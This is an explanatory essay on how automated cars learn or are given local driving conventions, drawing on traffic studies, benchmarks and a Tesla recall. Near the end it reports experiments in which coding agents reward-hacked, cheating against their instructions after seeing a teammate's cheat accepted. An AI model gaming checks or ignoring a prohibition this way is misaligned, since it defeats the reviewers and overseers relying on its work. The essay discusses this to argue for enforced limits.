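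Automated cars have had trouble with a more basic skill, recognising when someone is letting them go first. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes research by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seats of the cars.

In one video, a self-driving car slows as it approaches a family of four standing beside a residential street in the United States, with no pedestrian crossing. The two adults wave the car on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross just as the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger rolls down the window, apologises and explains that the car is self-driving.

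The family and the car each gave way to the other, but at different times. The family waved to let the car go first, but the car's stop looked like a refusal and an invitation to cross. The car then moved off after the family had accepted. Siebinga and colleagues' simulated drivers got into similar trouble when one of them accelerated and then changed its plan.

Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, lists five elements of movement that drivers combine to make requests, make and accept offers, and show urgency: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. For example, a driver joining from a slip road can ask to merge by indicating and moving towards the line. A driver on the main road can make an offer by easing off to widen the gap, and the joining driver can accept by speeding up into it. If the joining driver waits too long, the other driver will probably take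 this as a refusal and close the gap.

Timing also causes problems at four-way junctions in the United States, where drivers have to work out who arrived first. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown explains that automated cars stop and then take a long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they move off at the same time as another car, so they stop again. Human drivers notice when another car creeps forward or slows slightly, and respond almost at once.

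Brown found that in unusual situations the cars in his recordings most often simply stopped. Other road users react to a stopped car, so stopping is not the neutral choice that designers may think it is. Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed automated shuttle buses over long periods, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A bus that stops to be safe can confuse the people around it, and if they make room for it, it should go without delay.

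Stopping also distorts the evidence a car could have used to learn the local convention. The family stepped into the road in response to a car that had been standing still for 11 seconds. A learner that recorded only the crossing would conclude that pedestrians here go first, although this family initially offered to wait.

These recordings show how the failures happen but not how often. People may be more likely to upload a video when something goes wrong, and the 2023 footage shows older software than today's. Brown still described the problem at four-way junctions in February 2026, but gave no figures.

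### Ways to fit an automated car to a new place

Suppose an automated car drives awkwardly when it first arrives in a city and smoothly six months later. Its developers may have trained it on recordings of local traffic, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich used a few observations to steer their agents towards a group's convention. Engineers may instead have adjusted it by hand, for example by shortening its wait at four-way junctions. Or the car may have updated its own predictions based on how people reacted to it, as Liu and colleagues' simulated car did with individual drivers.

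Only a car that revises its own expectations learns the way the driver abroad does. The other methods can still use reactions, but the learning is done by people or in a later round of training. Pelikan and Brown, for example, film people's reactions to automated vehicles, work out what went wrong, and pass their findings to robotics researchers, who can use them in new designs. This can correct a fault in every car at once, but a car that meets an unfamiliar custom can't adapt to it until the next version.

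An outsider can't tell which method was responsible just from seeing that the car has improved. In a better test, the developers would keep the software and its settings fixed, let the car drive in the new city for several weeks, and check whether it predicts local drivers more accurately. If it does, it must be using what it has seen there. To find out whether it learns from reactions to its own manoeuvres, they could compare it with an identical car that receives only recordings of other drivers. Such tests need access to the software, and Brown's team said in 2023 that companies kept even their cars' road performance secret.

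### When locals adapt to the newcomer

While a newcomer is discovering the local convention, local people also learn from how the newcomer behaves. If an automated car always stops when someone gets in its way, local people can go first every time, whatever the usual rule.

In the merging game, drivers who take turns going first average 1.5 points per encounter. An automated car that always gives way gets only 1 point each time, while the other driver gets 2. This outcome is still an equilibrium. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite a 2018 prediction by Adam Millard-Ball that other road users would exploit automated vehicles in this way, perhaps until the vehicles could no longer operate in ordinary traffic.

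Researchers tested the idea during trials of slow automated shuttle buses in two Norwegian towns. Interviewers questioned 549 pedestrians and cyclists in Oslo and 516 in Kongsberg, in four rounds at each site, including one before the service began. The researchers expected people to be cautious at first, then to start going ahead of the shuttle after two or three months. They thought people might later become considerate again because they were reluctant to bully a weak road user.

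Oslo's cyclists changed most. The table compares the answers of those who met the shuttle regularly.

| | June 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| How often they yield to the shuttle, from 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 6.65 | 4.31 |
| Share who say they never yield | 3% | 30% |
| Agreement that they often cross ahead because it will stop, from 1 to 7 | 2.16 | 3.41 |

Even in September, most of these cyclists agreed that people should give way to the shuttle and not force it to stop. Some who agreed apparently broke this rule themselves. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectations about the shuttle may have changed while their normative expectations stayed the same.

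The evidence for a change is modest. The interviewers questioned whoever was passing rather than the same people each time, and only 32 of the cyclists in June had met the shuttle regularly, compared with 94 in September. The researchers also compared the two months on about eight questions and found two statistically significant differences in average answers. Their p-values were 0.014 and 0.044, and neither would pass a strict correction for that many comparisons.

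Kongsberg's pedestrians showed no sign of exploiting the shuttle, and in one of three crossing situations they reported yielding more often in September than in June. The shuttle ran only from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., while Oslo's ran from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., so Kongsberg's commuters had little chance to get used to it. Kongsberg is also a small town where people are more likely to be recognised, and some respondents told an interviewer that it was not acceptable there to be negative about new technology. They may have behaved more politely than people in Oslo, or only said they did.

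Between 15% and 25% of respondents also said they weren't sure the shuttle would stop, and video recordings showed that it often failed to yield when the law required it to. People with such doubts have good reason to let the shuttle go first, so Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that road users may exploit shuttles more as the shuttles get better at stopping.

### Whether people can tell which cars are automated

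How far local behaviour shifts depends partly on whether people can tell which cars are automated. Imagine a town where drivers take turns at merges. A share *x* of merging cars are automated and always wait, while the rest have human drivers who always go when it is their turn. By the same arithmetic as before, a through driver who can't tell the two apart gains by refusing to yield only when *x* is above about 85%. If automated cars are clearly marked, through drivers gain by refusing to yield to them however small *x* is.

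Real drivers can recognize an automated car without a label if it hesitates. Labeling a car as automated also doesn't always lead people to exploit it. In the simulator study by Ehrhardt and colleagues, UK participants more often merged ahead of a car that kept its speed if a light band marked it as automated. But when they were already on the motorway, they also more often let a marked car in. The numbers were small, and the researchers didn't test these differences statistically.

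Special treatment can mislead a car that learns from reactions. Suppose people in the town yield to each other 80% of the time but to the automated car only 30% of the time, because they know it will wait. After ten typical merges, in which people yield three times, the car would be over 99% sure that through traffic has priority here. That belief would correctly predict how people treat the car, but not how they treat each other. The cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues measured create the same risk.

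A car in this position could try to change how people treat it by sometimes taking its turn. But if drivers have come to expect it to wait, the first few attempts would be the most dangerous.

### How assistance changed giving way between people

Automation can also affect how human drivers treat each other. Shirado and colleagues studied this with 150 pairs of people, who drove small robotic cars over the internet. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road and had to pass each other. A driver could swerve off the road to let the other through, but this cut the swerving car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds together, and each participant could earn up to $1.50 per round by arriving quickly.

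If *b* is the value of driving straight through and *c* is the value lost by swerving, two drivers who take turns giving way each average *b* − *c*/2 per round. If both swerve every time, each gets *b* − *c*. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing.

In the main experiment, some pairs drove without assistance. Others had automatic braking, automatic steering, or both. The braking stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle, and the steering swerved the car at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

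Without assistance or messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6%, probably because it gave people more time to see what the other driver was doing. Automatic steering reduced it to 4.7%. The next table shows how often pairs took turns giving way over several rounds.

| Assistance | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages |
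|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

To take turns, one driver had to swerve early and slowly enough for the other to notice and go straight, and the other had to return the favour in the next round. Messages helped mainly with returning the favour. Drivers with automatic steering approached faster, so even if one swerved first, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. They also sent fewer messages.

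Each figure in the table comes from 15 pairs, so a few pairs that got into the habit of taking turns could account for much of the difference. Four pairs taking turns almost throughout would be enough to produce the 24.7%.

Shirado and colleagues describe the drivers with automatic steering as more self-centred, but the payoffs had changed too. If the automatic swerve costs *c*\*, and *c*\* is no more than *c*, a driver does at least as well by going straight, whatever the other driver does. Taking turns still pays more over time if *c*\* is more than half of *c*. In practice, drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, even more than pairs who had successfully taken turns, so they had little financial reason to miss turn-taking. Participants in general, though, were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them.

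The pairs with both kinds of assistance provide better evidence that something besides money was involved. The automatic manoeuvre cost them more than swerving voluntarily, so they would have earned the most by taking turns. Yet they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds even when they could send messages, compared with 24.7% for pairs without assistance. The researchers suggest that they may no longer have seen passing each other as a problem to solve together. They may also not have noticed that alternating would pay more, since they were in no danger of a head-on crash.

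Another 30 pairs gained or lost automatic steering after five rounds. The 15 pairs that gained it quickly stopped giving way to each other. The 15 that lost it did not start giving way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds, although they now risked a crash. They may have come to rely on precedent, as in Lewis's account, and kept following a pattern after the reason for it had gone. With so few pairs and only five rounds, the experiment can't show how long that would last. The pairs also had no convention when they started, whereas automated cars join roads where people have been giving way to each other for decades.

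## What written rules supply and what they leave out

A driver who moves abroad can read the local highway code first. It covers which side of the road to use, what the signs mean and who goes first at a roundabout, so the driver can learn these rules without relying on other drivers' reactions. But the code doesn't cover everything, so newcomers still need to learn some conventions from those reactions.

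### Why the text runs out

Economists have long recognised that a contract can't cover everything. The parties can't foresee every situation, and they often can't say in advance what would be best in the ones they do foresee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have made the same point about instructions to AI agents. Someone who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport quickly won't think to say how it should treat a queue at a lane closure. If the car pursues speed alone, it will sacrifice whatever the instruction left out.

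People fill gaps in written rules by falling back on the laws and norms around them, but these have gaps too. A rule must be general to cover many cases, so someone has to decide what it means in each one. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) summarises a Chinese rule that drivers changing lanes must not affect the normal movement of vehicles already in the lane they are joining. A strict reading would forbid almost any lane change in dense traffic, since the driver behind usually has to slow slightly, while a loose reading would permit pushing in. A court can settle the meaning only after a dispute reaches it, so a driver with a few seconds to decide has to guess how a court would see the manoeuvre, whether the police would care and whether other drivers would object.

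Written rules and practice can also change at different times. A parliament can change a right-of-way rule overnight, while drivers who haven't heard keep following the old one. On this argument, an agent has to work out which norms are in force when it acts, and much of the evidence is in how people behave and react.

Formally, an agent that doesn't know the local norms assigns a probability to each possible combination of what people classify as wrong, how they punish it and how they behave, and revises these probabilities as it gains experience. Let *V*\* be the expected reward of an agent that knows the norms from the start, and *V* that of the learner. The learner is competent to within ε if *V*\* − *V*, averaged over the places it might enter, is at most ε. If the only way to discover some rule is to break it and be punished, no learner can reduce ε to zero. A newcomer who has to discover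 ten such rules, losing 1 point for each, will end up at least 10 points behind a local.

### What a newcomer gains from writing

A sentence in a handbook can spare an agent from having to infer a norm. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed about twice as many tests when it had the norm in writing as when it had to infer it.

Advance notice matters most for rare dangers. In Japan, drivers must stop before a railway crossing and check both ways. Suppose that on one crossing in 10,000, a train is close enough to hit a driver who doesn't stop. A driver who crosses twice a day without stopping has a 93% chance of getting through a year safely. After a safe year in which nobody honks, that driver has reason to think stopping is pointless, and the first clear evidence otherwise could be a fatal collision.

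Newcomers also learn little from reactions about rules that everyone obeys. If nobody drives on the hard shoulder, a newcomer will never see anyone punished for it. The artificial agents that learned from public sanctions may have had this problem when their classifier kept learning after violations had become rare.

Written rules make it easier to hold drivers to account. After a crash, investigators can compare what a driver did with a published rule that applied to everyone. A car that had learned only from other drivers' reactions could provide a record of honks, but a car with a different history might have learned something else.

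A written rule also gives people grounds to criticise common practice. According to Ma and colleagues' notes on India, the law gives pedestrians priority at crossings without signals, but enforcement is inconsistent and drivers tend to slow down and assert themselves. A pedestrian forced back onto the kerb can cite the law to argue that the driver did wrong, which would not be possible if common practice were the only standard.

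### Looking up the local rule

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues) describes LLaDA (Large Language Driving Assistant), a system that consults the local driver handbook when something unexpected happens. LLaDA takes the full handbook and descriptions in words of the current plan, the scene and the unexpected event. A person or a vision model can supply the descriptions. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two key phrases, and a program finds every paragraph of the handbook that contains one of them. GPT-4 then reads those paragraphs and writes a new plan of under 20 words.

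In one LLaDA example, a driver licensed in California starts to turn right at a red light in New York City, and someone honks. LLaDA finds the rule against turning right on red in the local handbook and advises the driver to wait for green. The honk alone could have meant many things, but the handbook supplies a short list of possible offences to check it against.

LLaDA uses a reaction as a reason to look something up in the handbook, which works only if the handbook mentions the offence. When a driver going straight on in Germany reports a honk, LLaDA advises carrying on and ignoring it, unless an emergency vehicle is coming or the driver is in the way. That is sensible for a single honk. But LLaDA can't learn a custom from a pattern of reactions, because none of its four inputs is a record of earlier ones. Its advice would be much the same after a month of honks at the same junction.

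Li and colleagues showed 24 people LLaDA's instructions for eight cases, along with the relevant local law. About 83% of answers rated the instructions very or extremely useful, and 70% judged that they strictly followed the law. LLaDA improved automated driving only slightly. The researchers tested a planner trained on driving in Singapore, where people keep left, on recordings from Boston, where they keep right. With LLaDA, the planner's average distance from the path a human driver took fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. The test covered only three seconds of driving at a time, and local rules probably make little difference in most stretches that short.

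### Recognising where the car is

LLaDA has to be given the right handbook. Ma and colleagues tested whether models could infer the relevant rules from pictures alone. Their benchmark has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The questions never name the country, and some of the wrong answers would be right in another country, so a model has to interpret clues such as number plates and road markings.

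The researchers checked whether a question depended on the country by keeping the scene fixed and swapping in other countries' rules. This and other quality checks cut about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800, and another round of checks left the final set.

The researchers tested seven small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The best averaged 61% from the picture alone, but scores varied widely by country. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97% of perception questions correctly for the US but only 16% for Japan, where the stop sign is an inverted red triangle instead of an octagon. When the researchers added the relevant rule to the prompt, its score for Japan rose to 82%. The model could evidently perceive the signs but had lacked the rule for interpreting them.

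The researchers also removed the pictures for some of the models. The table shows overall accuracy. With four options, random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Neither picture nor rule | Picture only | Rule only | Picture and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% | 42% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemma3-12B | 46% | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49% | 61% | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47% | 59% | 65% | 78% |

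All four models did better with the rule and no picture than with the picture and no rule. This shows how much a written rule can help, but the comparison overstates the benefit because the researchers had already picked out the passage that each question was based on. On a real road, finding the relevant rule is a large part of the task. The models could also score well above chance with neither the rule nor the picture, partly by choosing cautious answers such as slowing down.

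Models tended to rely on whatever rule they received. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on perception questions fell from 88% to 63% when the model was given an irrelevant rule from the same country. A car given the wrong rule could therefore do worse than one that relied on its visual input.

Ma and colleagues then trained two models to do without the handbook. For each model, one copy answered with the handbook in its prompt, and a second copy learned to give similar answers without it. They replaced country names in the handbook with "this country" so that the second copy would have to connect the rules to what it saw. Accuracy from the picture alone rose from 58% to 76% for one model and from 61% to 77% for the other. The training didn't include the correct answers, but it used the same 5,053 questions as the test, so the results can't show how well the models would handle new scenes.

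### What the handbooks leave out

The benchmark's supporting notes do include some unwritten habits. Besides the Indian pedestrian crossings, they record that British drivers expect to let buses pull out, that American drivers do so less consistently, and that many drivers at Indian roundabouts fail to yield. But the researchers required every question to be based on a local rule, so a model could get full marks without being able to predict what drivers actually do.

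The handbooks are least helpful for the merge itself. Those for China, Japan, the UK and the US all require drivers joining a motorway to yield. But according to the survey by Dong and colleagues, drivers on Chinese main roads commonly slow down to let others in, while North American drivers rarely do. A newcomer who had read the Chinese and US handbooks would expect the same behaviour in both countries. Similarly, the Indian handbook prohibits unnecessary honking, but according to the survey, honking there is very common and often social. Someone relying on the handbook might mistake a friendly honk for a warning of danger.

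Written sources can also contradict each other. In the benchmark's scenario notes, turning left on red in India is prohibited by default, but in its Indian handbook it is generally allowed. A newcomer who watched a busy junction for an hour would learn which rule local drivers follow, but not which one is the law.

### Writing down what people do

If handbooks omit a habit, researchers can study it and write it down. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a simple game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths, and each could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points, lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. If they collided, the pedestrian ended with −150 points and the vehicle with −100.

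Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds against one another without knowing who their partners were. The researchers sorted the rounds by each pair's combined score and found three differences between good rounds and bad ones.

In good rounds, it soon became clear what would happen. To measure this, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes from the players' movements: the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle crosses first, or they collide. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities at each moment and added it up over the round. Good rounds typically totaled less than 5.27. Three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 1.58 bits, so a round would reach that total after about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty. The average round lasted 6.2 seconds.

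Good pairs also took complementary roles, with one pressing ahead while the other held back. The researchers expressed each player's attitude as an angle:

θ = arctan(*r*_other / *r*_self)

An angle near 0° means a player is pushing ahead, and one near 90° means they are giving way. *r*_other grows with the other player's average speed so far, while *r*_self grows with the player's own average speed and with how far their current speed exceeds the norm for all players. In good rounds, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°. Combining the two formulas cancels out the average speeds, so the sum is exactly 90° when one player is as much faster than normal as the other is slower, after scaling for the difference between walking and driving. The researchers call the angle "social value orientation", a term from psychology for how much people care about others' payoffs. In this game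 the angle depends only on speed, so a generous player and one who is slow for some other reason can get the same angle.

Finally, in good pairs, the player who started closer or faster usually went first. When the starting positions and speeds favoured neither player, the vehicle went first more often because it had less to lose in a collision.

### Giving the written norms to AI agents

Yang and colleagues put these three principles into a prompt for language models. They told the models to act decisively if the uncertainty passed 5.27, to speed up if both players were holding back, and to slow down if both were rushing. They also advised using an early advantage and said that vehicles should be more assertive than pedestrians.

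Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then had 24 new people play against four versions of the agent. With the version based on the written norms, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the version that knew only the rules of the game, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. People also scored more against this version than against any other, so the agent didn't raise the combined score at their expense.

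However, a much simpler prompt, which added only that the model feared a collision more than it wanted to get across, did nearly as well. The written norms beat it by 12%, so this one addition produced roughly 85% of the improvement over the basic version. The model with the written norms also received running figures for the uncertainty and the angles, which the other prompts lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the extra measurements.

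The researchers also trained networks to imitate the human players. In matches between programs, none did as well as the version with the written norms. The network trained only on the best rounds did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because its training data didn't show how players recover from a bad start. A short written summary can therefore preserve something that a learner misses when it copies good examples.

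The third principle mattered most when an agent played against a copy of itself. Two identical agents that ignore which of them is better placed tend to make the same move, so both go or both wait. Once they agree that the better-placed agent goes first, they can break the tie.

Norms found in interaction can therefore be written down and given to newcomers in advance. The researchers, rather than the players, wrote down the norms in this study, using thousands of recorded rounds and a score that showed which had gone well. A driver on a slip road has no such records or score. The players also couldn't honk or complain, so the study shows what helped them coordinate but not what they considered acceptable.

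The written norms also suit the game better than real roads. Players let the vehicle go first because the pedestrian lost more in a collision. On a real road, the same difference in harm is a reason for the driver to take more care. All six countries in Ma and colleagues' benchmark give pedestrians priority at crossings without signals. A car that followed the game's norm at those crossings would break the law, even though the norm accurately describes how people played.

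### When common practice breaks the rule

Many American drivers roll through stop signs when nobody is coming, although the law requires a full stop. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driving software could do the same. According to Tesla's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the cars could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The agency thought that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature and removed it with a software update.

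Tesla set the conditions for a rolling stop in advance, but a car that learned from reactions could easily have picked up the same custom. If people sanction only 5% of violations, seeing 100 rolling stops without a reaction would cut the car's estimated odds that a norm forbids them by a factor of about 170. An impatient honk at a driver who stops completely would lower the odds further.

A driver can break a traffic rule without being careless. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, about an automated car that is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

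The experts consistently put safety first and were willing to let compliance with the law depend on the context. Suryana and colleagues used the experts' answers to develop a framework in which a car may depart from a rule when strict obedience would undermine something more important. Any departure must be justified and stay within limits.

Crossing the line for a good reason, such as giving the cyclist more room, is different from following local custom, because the reason would apply even if nobody else crossed it. The description of the scene doesn't mention what drivers there usually do. Knowing that everyone crosses the line helps the car predict what other drivers will expect, but doesn't make the manoeuvre safe. All but one of the experts worked in the Netherlands, the US or the UK, so their views may not be typical of places where practice departs further from the law.

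Lawmakers can also write sensible exceptions into a rule. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour or less. A self-driving car with that exception in its written rules doesn't have to infer from other drivers' tolerance that overtaking is allowed.

### What tolerance shows

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* shows that tolerating violations can undermine a written rule. In Vaid's experiments with teams of coding agents, many agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, even though their instructions forbade cheating. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this.

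An agent that sees a cheat accepted correctly learns that this reviewer lets such cheats through, but it mistakenly treats this as permission. The effect of rejected cheats is harder to explain this way, because a rejection is evidence that the group objects. Perhaps seeing the cheat showed the agents a method they wouldn't otherwise have considered, and the rejection did little to deter them.

A group's tolerance of a practice is a poor guide to whether the practice is right, because the people who tolerate it may not be the ones it harms. Drivers who let each other roll through stop signs save time, while pedestrians bear much of the risk. People who disapprove may also stay silent because objecting takes effort or because they expect no one to support them.

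A single driver can't detect a small risk from experience. Suppose one rolling stop in 100,000 ends in a crash. Someone who makes two a day would crash about once every 137 years, so they would almost certainly conclude that the habit was harmless. But 54,000 cars doing the same would have about one crash a day. An automated car's software runs on the whole fleet, so its developers have to consider risks that no individual driver would notice.

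### Learning within fixed limits

One way to combine written rules with learning from other drivers' reactions is to let a car learn conventions only within limits set by law and safety. This would restrict merging very little. The car can still indicate and move towards the line, which is a legal way of asking to be let in, and merge once a driver in the through lane slows down. It gives up only the option of going first and relying on the other driver to brake. If 80% of through drivers respond to the request, an average of one car would pass for every four merge attempts before someone made room. If 30% respond, the average is about two cars per attempt.

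The limits matter more when the custom itself is illegal, but even then they restrict only what the car does, and it can still learn to expect the custom from others. In Pittsburgh, for example, an automated car going straight can wait for an oncoming driver to make the customary left turn, because nothing obliges it to move the moment the light turns green. When the car is turning left, it can let oncoming cars go first. A car that lets others use the custom but never uses it itself might puzzle or irritate local people, and some might take advantage of it, as they may with a car that always gives way.

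A limit also has to hold regardless of the learner's other considerations. Vaid's agents had a written prohibition, but many ignored it once they had seen another agent do so. Wang and colleagues' merging planner could give up its safety margin for a large enough expected gain. A separate program that blocks prohibited moves avoids this problem, whatever the car has learned. But it needs an exact definition of what to block, which rules such as the Chinese one on changing lanes don't provide. A very strict program could also leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry if the only way past crosses a solid line.

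Fixed limits suit some rules better than others. A full stop at a stop sign is easy to define and check, and takes a few seconds. A rule that a merge must not affect another driver's normal movement depends on what local drivers regard as normal, so the car has to learn part of the rule's meaning from local practice. Developers could still set a minimum gap and a maximum amount of braking the car may impose on others, and let it learn local expectations within that range. When local practice repeatedly conflicts with the limits, the car can record the conflict and leave its developers or the authorities to decide whether the limit or the practice should change.
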